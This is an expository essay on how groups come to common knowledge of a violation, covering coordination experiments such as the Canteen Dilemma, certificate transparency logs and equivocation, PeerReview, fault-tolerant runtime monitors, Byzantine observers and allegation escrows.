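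On a square grid with the same r, each inspector sees 221 signals, and a neighbor sees 21 that she does not. She cannot predict any one of these, but she can predict roughly what share will be favorable, and her prediction improves as r grows. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that for large enough r, there is an equilibrium in which each agent very probably takes the right action. The larger number of unshared signals makes coordination possible here.

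### Why the two results are compatible

Frick and colleagues fix p and let the number of rounds grow, whereas Awaya and Krishna fix the number of rounds and look for values of p at which correlation matters. These values lie between the two columns of the table of confidence levels, so they run from 94 to 96 percent after two rounds and from about 98.7 to 99.97 percent after five. As the number of rounds grows, this range moves towards 100 percent and eventually lies above any fixed p.

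After that, *v* is common p-belief whenever both inspectors have had at least one sighting. The chance that one of them has had none is about 2 × 0.2ᵀ with or without correlation, so it falls by a factor of five with each round. Frick and colleagues' theorem does not cover this example, because it requires every observation to be possible in every state, but the direct calculation gives the same conclusion.

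Before that, the difference can be large. The next table gives the number of rounds after which q first reaches the required confidence.

| Required confidence | Rounds if independent | Rounds if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 2 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 11 |

Correlation also makes it slightly more likely that both inspectors have seen the violation. After two rounds, this probability is 93.4 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for independent results. If 90 percent confidence is enough to act, correlated results are therefore slightly better.

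### A better instrument or more overlap?

When observers will watch for a long time, Frick and colleagues recommend improving the information of the worst-informed observer. This applies to many games, as long as the best outcome would be a strict equilibrium if the state were common knowledge, and each observer needs to act differently in each state. They consider it ineffective to give observers information about one another's observations that reveals nothing more about the state.

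At the river, giving Ben a view as good as Ada's would raise λ from 0.025 to 0.053. Because λ more than doubles, watching with the better view works better than watching for twice as long with the worse one, given enough days. When the budget is large and each day of observation has a cost, the best arrangement has the highest λ per unit of cost.

Two instruments can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one gives Ada a Chernoff distance of 0.05 and Ben 0.02, while the other gives Ada 0.02 and Ben 0.05. Either instrument alone gives a λ of 0.02. If both inspectors use both instruments, and the instruments' errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, λ is 0.07.

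The weakest observer also matters over a few rounds. Suppose that in each round Ada misses a violation a fifth of the time and Ben misses it two fifths of the time, independently. After five rounds, Ada can be only about 99.0 percent sure that Ben has seen it, whatever she has seen herself. Giving Ben a better instrument that cuts his miss rate to a fifth raises this figure to 99.97 percent, while giving Ada a better one does not change it.

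Awaya and Krishna's result adds a reason to avoid shared causes of error when the inspectors need great confidence and have several rounds. If fog hides the site from both windows at once, the inspectors would do better to look at different times. But the comparison holds individual accuracy fixed, so moving Ben to Ada's window may still be worthwhile if he sees much more from there, even though it may make his misses coincide with hers.

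Openly sharing observations is a different kind of overlap. If Ada and Ben announce every sighting to each other face to face, the first announcement makes *v* common knowledge. After two rounds, the chance that neither has seen the violation is 0.16 percent with independent results and 1.44 percent with correlated ones, so independent observations are still better.

In large groups, seeing only other observers' actions helps much less than seeing their signals. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, study rational agents who receive private signals and watch their neighbors' past actions. In any equilibrium, the speed of learning has an upper limit that depends only on the distribution of the private signals, not on the number of agents. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proves that whatever strategies the agents follow, at least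 one of them learns no faster than a fixed rate.

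## How do people act when knowledge is shared but not common?

Ada and Ben's strict rule lets them issue the stop order only when the violation is common knowledge. In experiments, people respond differently to an announcement everyone hears than to news each person gets alone. But when they have to work out which situation they are in, many act as if a few layers of "she knows that I know" guaranteed success. Psychologists usually call these finite layers shared knowledge, which is another name for mutual knowledge.

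### Loudspeakers and messengers

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants decided whether to attempt a risky joint task that paid off only if their partner attempted it too. Some learned that a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs to both partners. Others learned that a messenger had told both of them, or that each had found out separately. More participants attempted the task after the broadcast than in the other two conditions.

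These decisions have the structure of a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch large prey together or smaller prey alone. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes a version in which the hunters cannot talk to each other. Participants were more willing to go after the large prey when a public smoke signal had revealed it than when the hunters had learned of it through a series of one-way messages. According to *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), people are also sensitive to whether knowledge is common in many other situations, including market cooperation, innuendo, help from bystanders and moral condemnation.

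The instructions in the stag hunt experiments told participants who knew what, whereas Ada and Ben would have to work this out from what they see of each other. The results also don't show whether participants reasoned about their partner's knowledge at all. A loudspeaker might prompt people to cooperate without any such reasoning, just as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm together.

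### What people infer from a public event

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker asked people what the characters in a story know about each other. In their second study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards, Edward and Sally, who both see a student spill coffee in a library. In the public version, the guards stand in the open, and each sees that the other saw the spill. In the private version, bookshelves hide them from each other. In two other versions, each guard secretly learns something about what the other knows, but only up to a finite order.

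Participants then judged a sentence about the guards' knowledge with 18 layers of "knows that", too many for anyone to be expected to follow. They only had to choose among three commentators. The first thought that such a sentence holds however many layers it has, the second thought that it does not, and the third thought that there is no way to know. After the public version, 89.5 percent sided with the first commentator, compared with 17.5 percent after the private one. In a first study, 60 participants read stories instead, and the difference was smaller. After a public event, 63.3 percent chose the first commentator, compared with 23.3 percent when only one character knew that the other knew.

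Most people can therefore get from "we both saw it, in full view of each other" to knowledge of any depth without working through the layers one by one. This resembles Lewis's account, in which a shared situation gives people reason to believe every layer. But a minority drew the same conclusion where it did not follow. After the private version of the cartoon, participants' confidence that Edward held beliefs with two, four or six layers averaged 30 to 36 on a 100-point scale, although nothing in the cartoon supported such beliefs. Some of this may only reflect a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale. That reluctance could not have affected the choice of commentator, so at least some of the error seems to be real.

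Participants in these studies judged fictional characters and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### The Canteen Dilemma

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had participants play a game for money and work out the depth of their knowledge themselves. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work between 8:00 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and her office. They would like to have coffee together, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00.

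Each participant in the main experiment started with $10 and lost some of it in every round. The loss depended on her choice, her colleague's choice, and how certain she said she was that the two matched.

| Outcome | Loss if "very certain" | If "somewhat certain" | If "very uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the canteen before 9:00 | $0.01 | $0.29 | $0.69 |
| Both go to their offices | $0.02 | $0.58 | $1.39 |
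| They go to different places, or someone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later | $9.21 | $2.77 | $1.39 |

Suppose Ada arrives at 8:30 and Ben at 8:40. Each knows that both arrived in time, but a chain of two steps leads to a case in which at least one of them did not.

```
   Ada 8:30, Ben 8:40   ---Ben---   Ada 8:50, Ben 8:40   ---Ada---   Ada 8:50, Ben 9:00
```

If both had arrived ten minutes earlier, the chain would be one step longer. However early they arrive, some chain still leads to 9:00, so it is never common knowledge that they are both in time. The electronic mail game has the same structure, except that its layers build up through messages instead of being present from the start.

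The only plan that never splits the pair is for both to go to their offices every time. Any other sensible plan has a latest time for going to the canteen, and someone who arrives at that time goes there while a colleague who arrives ten minutes later goes to her office. An earlier limit does not help, because the two can still arrive on either side of it, and they also miss some chances to have coffee. Bolander and colleagues prove that if all pairs of arrival times are equally likely, the best joint plan is either never to go to the canteen or for each to go whenever they arrive before 9:00. With these penalties, never going is better. Two participants who always chose the office and said they were very certain would each have $9.80 left after ten rounds.

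None of the participants achieved this. The main experiment had 680 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two classroom experiments at the Technical University of Denmark had 80 and 42 students, who started with an imaginary $30 and played up to 30 rounds. The 802 participants made 7,432 choices in all.

| Arrival time | What the participant knows about "we both arrived before 9:00" | Share choosing the canteen |
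|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | It is false | Few |
| 8:50 | It may be false | About 50% |
| 8:40 | It is true, but her colleague may not know that | About 90% |
| 8:30 or earlier | It is true, and her colleague knows that | Nearly all |

Participants' choices changed most between arrival times of 8:50 and 8:40. A participant who knew that she and her colleague had both arrived in time usually went to the canteen, even though at 8:40 she could not be sure that her colleague knew this too.

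This cost participants most of their money on average. When one colleague arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs ended up in different places. The online participants kept an average of $2.36 of their $10, and 53 percent lost everything. Only 46 of the 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with money left. The students did slightly better per round but also kept only about a quarter of their starting sum.

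### Mistaken certainty or a realistic bet?

Going to the canteen may have been rational despite these losses, because the office is safe only if the colleague also chooses it, and most colleagues did not. For example, a participant who arrives at 8:40 has a colleague who arrives at 8:30 or 8:50. If 95 percent of people who arrive at 8:30 go to the canteen and half of those who arrive at 8:50 do, she has about a 72 percent chance of meeting her colleague there. Going to the canteen and saying she is "somewhat certain" would cost her an average of about $0.97, while going to her office would cost at least $1.39, whatever certainty she reported.

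Her stated certainty matters more. If she goes to the canteen and says she is "very certain", her average loss rises to about $2.50. Someone who always said "very uncertain" could never lose more than $1.39 in a round, whatever they chose. The online participants' penalties averaged $1.59, so they would have done better by saying this every time. Even if going to the canteen was a reasonable bet, many participants failed to see how risky it was.

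The participants' answers after the game support the same conclusion. Bolander et al. asked them to imagine agreeing with their colleague beforehand on a time when it would be safe to go to the canteen. An agreement removes most of the worry about what the other person will do, so this question tests whether participants understood the problem itself. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that no such time exists.

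Another question gives weaker evidence. When participants were asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 percent said it was common knowledge that going to the canteen was safe. By the chain-of-worlds test, "we both arrived before 9:00" is only third- or fourth-order mutual knowledge in that case. But the question defined "safe" as both having arrived before 9:00, which someone who arrives at 8:10 knows to be true. Many participants may also have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, as Bolander and colleagues acknowledge.

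They ran another version with 12 students on an artificial intelligence course, partly because online participants could not be sure that their partners had seen the same rules or were even human. An experimenter read the rules aloud to the whole class. Two players each received a card numbered from 2 to 10, with the two numbers differing by one, and each secretly chose a white or a black stone. Two white stones earned each player an imaginary $2, but only if both cards were below 9. Two black stones earned each player $1. If the stones did not match, both players lost everything they had won so far.

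With a card of 8, which corresponds to arriving at 8:50, only about 20 percent of choices were white, compared with about half choosing the canteen in the main experiments. The harsher penalty may have made the students more careful near the limit, but it did not change their behavior with lower cards. With a 6, which corresponds to 8:30, more than 90 percent chose white, and nobody chose black with a 5 or lower.

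In interviews afterwards, most of the students said white was safe below some number, usually around 6 or 7. One wanted "a little bit of padding" below 9, a safety margin that does not help. Others had a more realistic reason for choosing white. One student had worked out that any limit would "just keep going backwards" until only black was safe, but had not considered playing that way once the game began. Another doubted that many people think even three steps ahead.

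Bolander and colleagues call the pattern "the curse of shared knowledge". They offer the plausible conjecture that people either cannot tell deep shared knowledge from common knowledge or assume that their partner cannot. Most participants' answers to the question about a prior agreement support the first explanation, while some interviews support the second. The distinction matters when designing a procedure for Ada and Ben, because inspectors who overlook the risk need someone to point it out, while those who see it but expect their partner to overlook it need a public agreement on what both will do.

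The experiments with loudspeakers and messengers are consistent with this, because their instructions told participants which kind of knowledge they had, whereas participants in the Canteen Dilemma had to deduce it from an arrival time. Bolander and colleagues add that some of the earlier participants also had trouble telling one order of shared knowledge from another.

### Repeating the game

Participants learned little from their losses. The share choosing the canteen stayed near 90 percent at 8:40 and near 50 percent at 8:50 from the first round to the last. After ending up in a different place from their partner, participants became less certain around the critical times. The online participants also went to the canteen a little less often, but this did not improve their results because their subsequent failures came at earlier arrival times. Similarly, after one mismatch with a 6 and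 a 7, two of the students with cards became wary of both numbers but kept playing white with lower ones.

Participants played the game repeatedly, but each round brought new arrival times, so nobody gathered evidence about a single fact as Ada and Ben do at the river. In the Canteen Dilemma, a colleague is usually as likely to arrive ten minutes later as ten minutes earlier. For any p above 1/2, a p-evident event that includes one arrival time must therefore also include the next, all the way to 9:00. This means "we both arrived in time" never becomes common p-belief for any such p, however early the colleagues arrive. At the river, ten days were enough for common 0.98-belief in the violation. An inspector who treated that as common knowledge would rarely come to harm, but the same habit ruined more than half of the online participants. These experiments do not test whether people who watch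 the same thing for days can tell the two situations apart.

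## Can records and cross-checks give a group knowledge of a violation?

Players in the Canteen Dilemma had to judge for themselves how deep their shared knowledge went. Many computer networks instead follow published procedures for recording, comparing and passing on what each machine receives, so one can work out which form of group knowledge a procedure produces. These procedures are especially useful against equivocation, the making of incompatible statements to different observers.

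### How a certificate log works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certification authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank. If an authority issues such a certificate to an impostor, by mistake or on purpose, the impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets people find these certificates. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, described the first version, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, replaced it in 2021. It works in four steps:

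1. An authority submits a certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
2. The operator adds the certificate and publishes a signed tree head, a short signed summary of the whole list.
3. The website presents the timestamp along with its certificate. A browser can refuse certificates that come without one.
4. People who watch the log, for example on the bank's behalf, download every new entry and look for certificates that the bank did not request.

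The summary relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. In practice, nobody can find two inputs that produce the same string. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until only one string, the root, remains.

```
                 root
               /      \
             g          h
           /   \      /   \
          a     b    c     d
          |     |    |     |
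       cert 1 cert 2 cert 3 cert 4
```

To prove that certificate 3 is on the list, the operator sends only *d* and *g*. The browser hashes the certificate to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h* to get the root, which must match the signed one. A similar proof shows that yesterday's list is the beginning of today's, so the operator has not deleted or changed anything. For a list of a billion certificates, neither proof needs more than 31 strings.

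If the operator follows the rules, an impostor can use a certificate for at most twice the promised period before it appears in the public log. But a public record is not a public event in the sense used earlier, because the right people may not have checked the log, as Laurie and colleagues point out. If only Ada has read an entry, she alone knows about it until she tells someone. One person's knowledge is often enough, because the bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate as soon as that person warns it, although the authority may refuse.

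### One log, two histories

Suppose Ada watches the log for a bank, and Ben is one of the bank's customers. The log's operator is working with an impostor and keeps two lists, one with the impostor's certificate for Ben's browser and one without it for Ada. Ben's browser receives a valid timestamp, a signed head and a correct proof that the certificate is on the list. Ada downloads every entry on her list, computes the root, finds that it matches the signed head for her list, and sees nothing suspicious.

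In this case, the violation *v* is that the operator signed two incompatible heads. Ada knows that the operator signed hers, and Ben knows that it signed his. Together these facts imply *v*, but Ada and Ben each know only one of them. The violation is therefore distributed knowledge, as it was when Ada saw only the valve and Ben only the pump.

Checking more often does not help. The operator can extend both lists every day and prove to Ada that her new list continues her old one, and to Ben that his continues his. Ben gains nothing by asking the operator for more proofs either, because the operator will answer from Ben's list. (Asking also reveals to the operator which websites he visits.)

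Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their audits in this way, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They recommend that websites present timestamps from several logs, so that an impostor needs the cooperation of several operators. This makes the attack harder, but it does not let Ada or Ben detect when one has succeeded.

### What comparing signed heads achieves

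Ada and Ben can expose the operator by comparing heads, which engineers call gossip. Laurie and colleagues mention gossip but don't specify how to do it.

If the two heads cover lists of the same length but have different roots, the pair proves the violation, because a list has only one root. The comparison also works if Ben's head covers 900 certificates and Ada's covers 1,000. Ada has a full copy of her list, so she can compute the root of its first 900 entries. If this differs from the root Ben received, the two signed heads and her copy together prove that the operator equivocated. If Ben's list is longer, Ada can wait until hers overtakes it. She can do all of this without the operator's cooperation.

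Such a proof is transferable evidence, meaning that it convinces people even if they don't trust whoever passed it on. If operators did not sign their heads, the operator could deny having shown Ben the other list, and an outsider could not tell who was lying. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call such disputes between two accusers "he-said-she-said situations" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. Signatures settle them, because only someone with the operator's key could have signed both heads. If a thief signed one of the heads, the pair at least proves that the key is no longer safe, which is also a reason to stop trusting the log.

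If the operator ignores Ada's request for a proof, she has no such evidence to show anyone else. Others can only send the same request and see whether they get a reply.

How much the group knows depends on where the evidence has gone.

| What has happened | Who knows of the violation | Group knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben have each checked their own head | Neither | Distributed |
| Ben's head reaches Ada | Ada | Individual |
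| Ada sends Ben both heads, and they arrive | Both, and Ben knows that Ada knows | First-order mutual |
| Ben's acknowledgement reaches Ada | Both, and each knows that the other knows | Second-order mutual |
| Instead of writing to Ben, Ada posts both heads on a channel that is sure to reach every user sooner or later | Eventually, every user | Eventual common |
| Instead of sending anything, Ada and Ben lay the heads side by side at a meeting | Both, at the same moment | Common |

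A signature removes doubt about whether Ben will believe the evidence, but not about whether he received it, so if messages may get lost, Ada and Ben still face the two generals' problem. An attacker who controls Ben's connection may also be able to stop the head he holds from reaching Ada, in which case the violation stays distributed knowledge.

The usual response to a dishonest log requires much less than common knowledge. Each browser maker keeps its own list of trusted logs, so it can drop the log as soon as it sees the evidence, whatever the other makers know. If all the makers had to drop it at once, they would need something like a dated announcement and a deadline.

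### PeerReview and its witnesses

Certificate Transparency records one kind of statement by a few operators, while *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies similar methods to every message in a network of computers. The paper begins with an idealized design in which a trusted party instantly forwards every message to all the computers in the same order. Every message would then be a public announcement, and a message that broke the rules would be common knowledge at once. PeerReview works without the trusted party, but with a delay.

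Each computer keeps a log of the messages it has sent and received. Every entry has a hash that depends on the one before it:

```
   hash of entry k  =  H( hash of entry k − 1, number of entry k, type of entry k, H(content of entry k) )
```

A computer signs its latest hash and attaches it to each message it sends and each receipt it returns. The signed hash commits the computer to everything in its log so far, because changing an old entry would change all later hashes.

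Suppose a server has 10 units of storage and grants 5 to Ada's computer and 8 to Ben's at the same time. Each grant looks proper to the computer that receives it. The server could try to hide the conflict by keeping two logs, one with Ada's request and one with Ben's. PeerReview prevents this by giving every computer a set of witnesses. Ada's and Ben's computers must forward the server's signed hashes to its witnesses, who request all the log entries between the earliest and latest hashes. If the server has kept two logs, no single chain of entries can contain all the hashes it signed, and the witnesses have proof of equivocation. If it has kept a single log, they run the recorded inputs through a correct copy of the server's program and compare the outputs. The correct copy would not grant 13 units out of 10, so the outputs differ and the witnesses have proof of a violation.

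If the server does not answer, the witnesses cannot tell whether it is refusing or the network is slow. PeerReview therefore calls a computer *exposed* if there is proof against it and *suspected* if it has left a challenge unanswered. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering. The other computers regularly fetch the evidence and unanswered challenges from the witnesses and check them independently.

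The first part of the guarantee is that no correct computer ever exposes another correct one or suspects it forever. The second is that if a computer sends a message that breaks the rules, and the message affects a correct computer directly or through others, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect some faulty computer that was involved. That computer may be an accomplice rather than the original culprit. For example, if a client asks for storage it is not entitled to and the server covers up the request, the other computers see only the server's replies.

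PeerReview also cannot check whether a computer reports the outside world accurately. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Similarly, a sensor that always reports "pump off" would leave a consistent log even at a site that was breaking the rule.

The guarantee that violations come to light assumes that each computer or at least one of its witnesses is correct. If a faulty computer has only faulty witnesses, they can ignore what it does. They still cannot frame anyone, because the other computers check every proof themselves. In a network of 1,000 computers of which up to a tenth are faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to be certain of having a correct one. By the paper's formula, 8 are enough if one accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that some computer in the network has only faulty witnesses. The formula assumes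 that witnesses fail independently, so it would understate the risk if an attacker could choose which ones to corrupt. Witnesses must also be willing to do the work, and *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) says that PeerReview does not withstand selfish participants.

When a violation leaves a proof, PeerReview gives the correct computers nearly eventual common knowledge of it. A correct computer that holds the proof can expect every other correct computer to obtain it eventually and to expect the same of the rest. This depends on Haeberlen and colleagues' assumption that a message between correct computers arrives if the sender repeats it often enough, since eventual common knowledge of new facts cannot arise over links that may fail permanently. A suspicion gives them less, because it shows only that a challenge remains unanswered.

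This is enough for the planned response, because each correct computer can stop dealing with an exposed or suspected one when it learns of the problem, without waiting for the others. But PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct computer. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore do not consider it sufficient where a fault does irreparable harm, such as deleting every copy of a file.

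### How many verdicts monitors need

In runtime monitoring, programs called monitors watch a system while it runs and must report promptly. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, study monitors that each hold one piece of information. Each monitor writes its piece to a shared memory, reads what is there, possibly several times, and gives a verdict that it cannot change. Any number of monitors may crash, so none can wait for another. The verdicts together must show whether the system is obeying its rule.

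For the original permit, two verdicts are enough. Ada's monitor writes "valve open" and Ben's writes "pump running". Each writes before it reads, so whichever writes second reads both entries and reports a violation. The other may have read the memory too early to detect it. If neither crashes, at least one monitor knows *v*, but *v* need not be mutual knowledge. In many systems, a single alarm starts a recovery program, such as one that restarts the system, so individual knowledge is enough to trigger the response.

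Two verdicts are not enough if later reports can reverse the answer. Fraigniaud and colleagues use the example of choosing a leader. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo must each name a lead inspector. Everyone who has reported must name the same person, and that person must have reported too. The monitors give green, orange or red verdicts.

| New report | Do the reports so far obey the rule? | Verdict of the new monitor |
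|---|---|---|
| Ada names Ben | No, because Ben has not reported | Orange |
| Ben names Ben | Yes | Green |
| Cleo names Cleo | No, because the names differ | Red |

The reports obey the rule exactly when there is at least one green verdict and no red one. Ada's monitor has to give its verdict after the first report because Ben's monitor may have crashed. If the only possible verdicts were "yes" and "no", and a single "no" counted as an alarm, Ada's monitor would have to output "no", and the alarm would remain even after Ben's report made the reports obey the rule.

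Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no other way of combining two verdicts works for this rule either. Their proof uses a fact that resembles the chain-of-worlds test. The possible runs of two monitors form a connected graph in which neighboring runs look the same to one of the monitors, so that monitor has to give the same verdict in both.

The number of verdicts a rule needs depends on how often the answer can change as reports come in. A rule's alternation number is the length of the longest sequence of growing sets of reports in which the answer changes at every step. The table shows a sequence of length three, which is the longest possible for choosing a leader. Fraigniaud and colleagues construct a general monitor that handles any rule with alternation number k using at most k + 1 verdicts. They also show that this is nearly optimal. If there are n monitors, then for every k below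 n, some rule with alternation number k needs at least k verdicts, and for k = n, some rule needs n + 1.

These results cover monitors that report once. For rules about how a system behaves over time, *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Fraigniaud, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2016) reports that an existing logic with four verdicts gives inconsistent results in some cases. A journal article with the same title, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, shows that 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are enough for a rule with alternation number k, which is eight verdicts when k is three.

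Collecting the verdicts turns distributed knowledge into individual knowledge for the collector. Ada's monitor, which issued the verdict "orange", may never receive enough information to determine whether the rule was broken. The collector also has to know that no more verdicts are coming, because a lone orange means a violation only if Ben's monitor issues no verdict. A collector who can act alone then needs nothing further. If the response required Ada and Ben to act together, the collector would still have to inform them both and would face the usual problems with messages.

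### When the observers may be faulty

A crashed monitor stops sending reports, but it does not send false ones. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying or malfunctioning and recording things that never happened. Designers usually assume that at most f agents are faulty, without knowing which.

*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi et al., 2019) explains why a chain of messages is not enough to inform anyone when some people may be faulty. If Ada tells Cleo of a violation and Cleo tells Ben, Cleo could have invented it. If up to f people may be faulty, Ben needs direct reports from f + 1 people, because f of the reports could be false. When reports pass through other people, two that share a faulty messenger may be worth no more than one.

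Ben also has to consider that he may be faulty himself. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) describe this as a brain-in-a-vat problem in *Fire!*. If any agent may malfunction in any way and none has access to a common clock, even a correct agent cannot rule out that its own records are false, so it can never know that an event took place or that it is working correctly. An agent may still be able to discover that it is faulty if it compares its recorded actions with the ones its instructions allow, as Kuznets and colleagues note.

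Two weaker notions take the place of knowledge:

```
   belief    B_i φ  =  K_i (correct_i → φ)     i knows that φ is true if i is working correctly
   hope      H_i φ  =  correct_i → B_i φ       if i is working correctly, i believes φ
```

Hope describes what an agent learns from another agent's report. When Ada tells Ben that there is a violation, he learns at most that if she is working correctly, she believes it. If she is faulty, "Ada hopes *v*" is true whatever happened at the site, so he learns nothing about the violation from it. According to *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023), belief does not properly capture what an agent learns from such a message. The paper credits Schlögl and Schmid with showing that f + 1 chains of such reports are enough for belief if the chains share no agents.

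The meaning of "everyone" must also change, because a group cannot count on its faulty members to know anything. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) defines common belief for a group whose members may differ between possible situations. If the group is "the inspectors who are working correctly", each member can reason about what the others believe without knowing who they are.

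Fruzsa and colleagues use these notions to analyze a joint response that need not be simultaneous. If one correct agent acts, all correct agents must eventually act, and no correct agent may act unless a correct agent observed the trigger. If agents can fail only by crashing, it is enough for any agent that sees or hears of a violation to act and notify everyone else. With Byzantine agents, a single false alarm would set off the whole group under this rule.

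Suppose there are four inspectors, at most one is faulty, and every message between correct inspectors eventually arrives. The following rule solves the problem:

- Send everyone an alarm if you have seen the violation yourself or have alarms from two different inspectors.
- Act once you have alarms from three different inspectors, counting your own.

One faulty inspector cannot start the process, because a correct inspector who has seen nothing waits for a second alarm before sending her own. If a correct inspector acts, at least two of her three alarms came from correct inspectors, who sent them to everyone. So every correct inspector eventually has two alarms and sends her own, and each then has the three alarms she needs to act.

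Fruzsa and colleagues show that this kind of response requires eventual common hope that a correct agent observed the trigger. For this task, eventual mutual hope is enough to produce eventual common hope, so the agents don't have to establish the higher orders separately. A simultaneous response requires exact common knowledge of the trigger, even without faulty agents, and alarms with uncertain delivery times cannot provide that.

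Guarding against lies also takes more observers. According to *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023), reaching agreement despite f Byzantine agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total, but f + 1 are enough if agents can only crash.

Transferable evidence reduces the number of reports needed. If one inspector may be lying, Ben needs two independent reports of an oil slick. But he needs only one messenger, even a dishonest one, to bring him two conflicting heads signed by the log's operator, because signing both is itself the violation. By contrast, if Ada signs a statement that the valve was open, her signature proves only that she made the statement, so Ben still needs a second witness to the valve.

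## What changes when observers choose whether to report?

The witnesses in PeerReview are computers programmed to pass on evidence, but people can keep what they have seen to themselves. A violation can therefore go unanswered because nobody knows of it, because those who know do not tell anyone, or because those they tell do nothing. Making violations easier to observe helps only in the first case.

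Lee and Suen, in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, describe a case in which an arrest was delayed even though people knew about the abuse. In 2008, the first report accusing the American football coach Jerry Sandusky of child abuse met with disbelief. The state attorney general told the accuser that the authorities needed more victims to come forward before they could charge Sandusky. He was arrested only after a witness made a second report in 2010, although accusers eventually alleged more than a hundred incidents.

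### Why a lone witness may wait

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) give two reasons why someone might be willing to support an accusation but not to make the first one. The accused can more easily retaliate against a single accuser or dismiss her as a liar. She may also be unsure whether what happened to her counts as wrongdoing until she hears that others object to the same behavior.

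They compare her situation to a stag hunt, but an isolated victim is worse off than the hunters because she may not know whether there is another victim.

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, points out that people may stay silent even when they know that others share their view, because they do not want to be among the few who say so publicly. A survey can show them how many agree, but it does not commit any of those people to speak.

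### How an escrow works

In an allegation escrow, a trusted agent keeps reports confidential and forwards them only when enough of them name the same person. Ayres and Unkovic propose it mainly for sexual harassment at universities. If the threshold is two, the agent holds the first report until a second one names the same person, then sends both to the authorities together.

Someone who files does not know whether hers is the first report, but she knows it will go forward only with at least one other. The secrecy also makes matching reports more convincing. If two students who have not spoken to each other describe the same behavior by a professor, neither can have copied the other's story from the news.

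An escrow would also solve Ada and Ben's problem with the blind. Suppose each inspector who sees the violation gives a signed stop order to an agent, who sends the site both orders together or neither. Both inspectors have seen the violation, so both sign, and the site has to stop. If Ben's blind had been down, he would not have signed, and the agent would have kept Ada's order. The agent would also keep her order if Ben's got lost on the way.

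The violation is still only first-order mutual knowledge when the orders go out. The earlier proof that the inspectors act only with common knowledge assumed that Ada's order goes out based only on what she has seen. Here it depends on what the agent has received from both Ada and Ben. They no longer have to coordinate two separate actions, but they have to trust the agent.

### What a higher threshold costs

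Suppose five observers each independently see evidence of a violation with probability 0.3, and everyone who sees it files a report. The table shows how often different thresholds lead to an investigation.

| Reports needed | Chance that a violation leads to an investigation | Chance that a particular witness's report goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 47% | 76% |
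| 3 | 16% | 35% |

Raising the threshold from one to two loses the 36 percent of cases in which exactly one observer sees the evidence. In return, no witness has to face the accused alone. With a threshold of one, a witness who files has a 24 percent chance of being the only one to file.

The higher threshold also protects people who have done nothing wrong. If each of five observers has an independent 2 percent chance of filing a baseless report, at least one such report arrives in 9.6 percent of cases, but two or more arrive in only 0.4 percent.

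The comparison so far assumes that witnesses file a report regardless of the threshold, but an escrow exists because many would not report openly. If only a fraction f of them would, open reporting leads to an investigation with probability 1 − (1 − 0.3f)⁵. When f is below about 40 percent, this probability is lower than the 47 percent for an escrow with a threshold of two, provided that every witness uses the escrow.

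Ayres and Unkovic would also let victims report directly, even after they have used the escrow. If a tenth of the witnesses report directly and the rest use the escrow, an investigation follows in about 51 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent if the rest say nothing.

These figures depend on the observers seeing evidence independently. If all five watched the same camera feed, all or none would see the evidence, and every threshold in the table would give 30 percent.

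Ayres and Unkovic simulate a university where some professors harass between one and four students. They assume that without an escrow, 10 percent of victims would complain directly. With one, 5 percent of those victims would use it instead, as would 15 percent of those who would otherwise stay silent.

| | Without escrow | With escrow, threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigating a professor who harassed one student | 10.0% | 9.5% |
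| Chance of investigating one who harassed four students | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average over all harassing professors | 27.3% | 31.2% |

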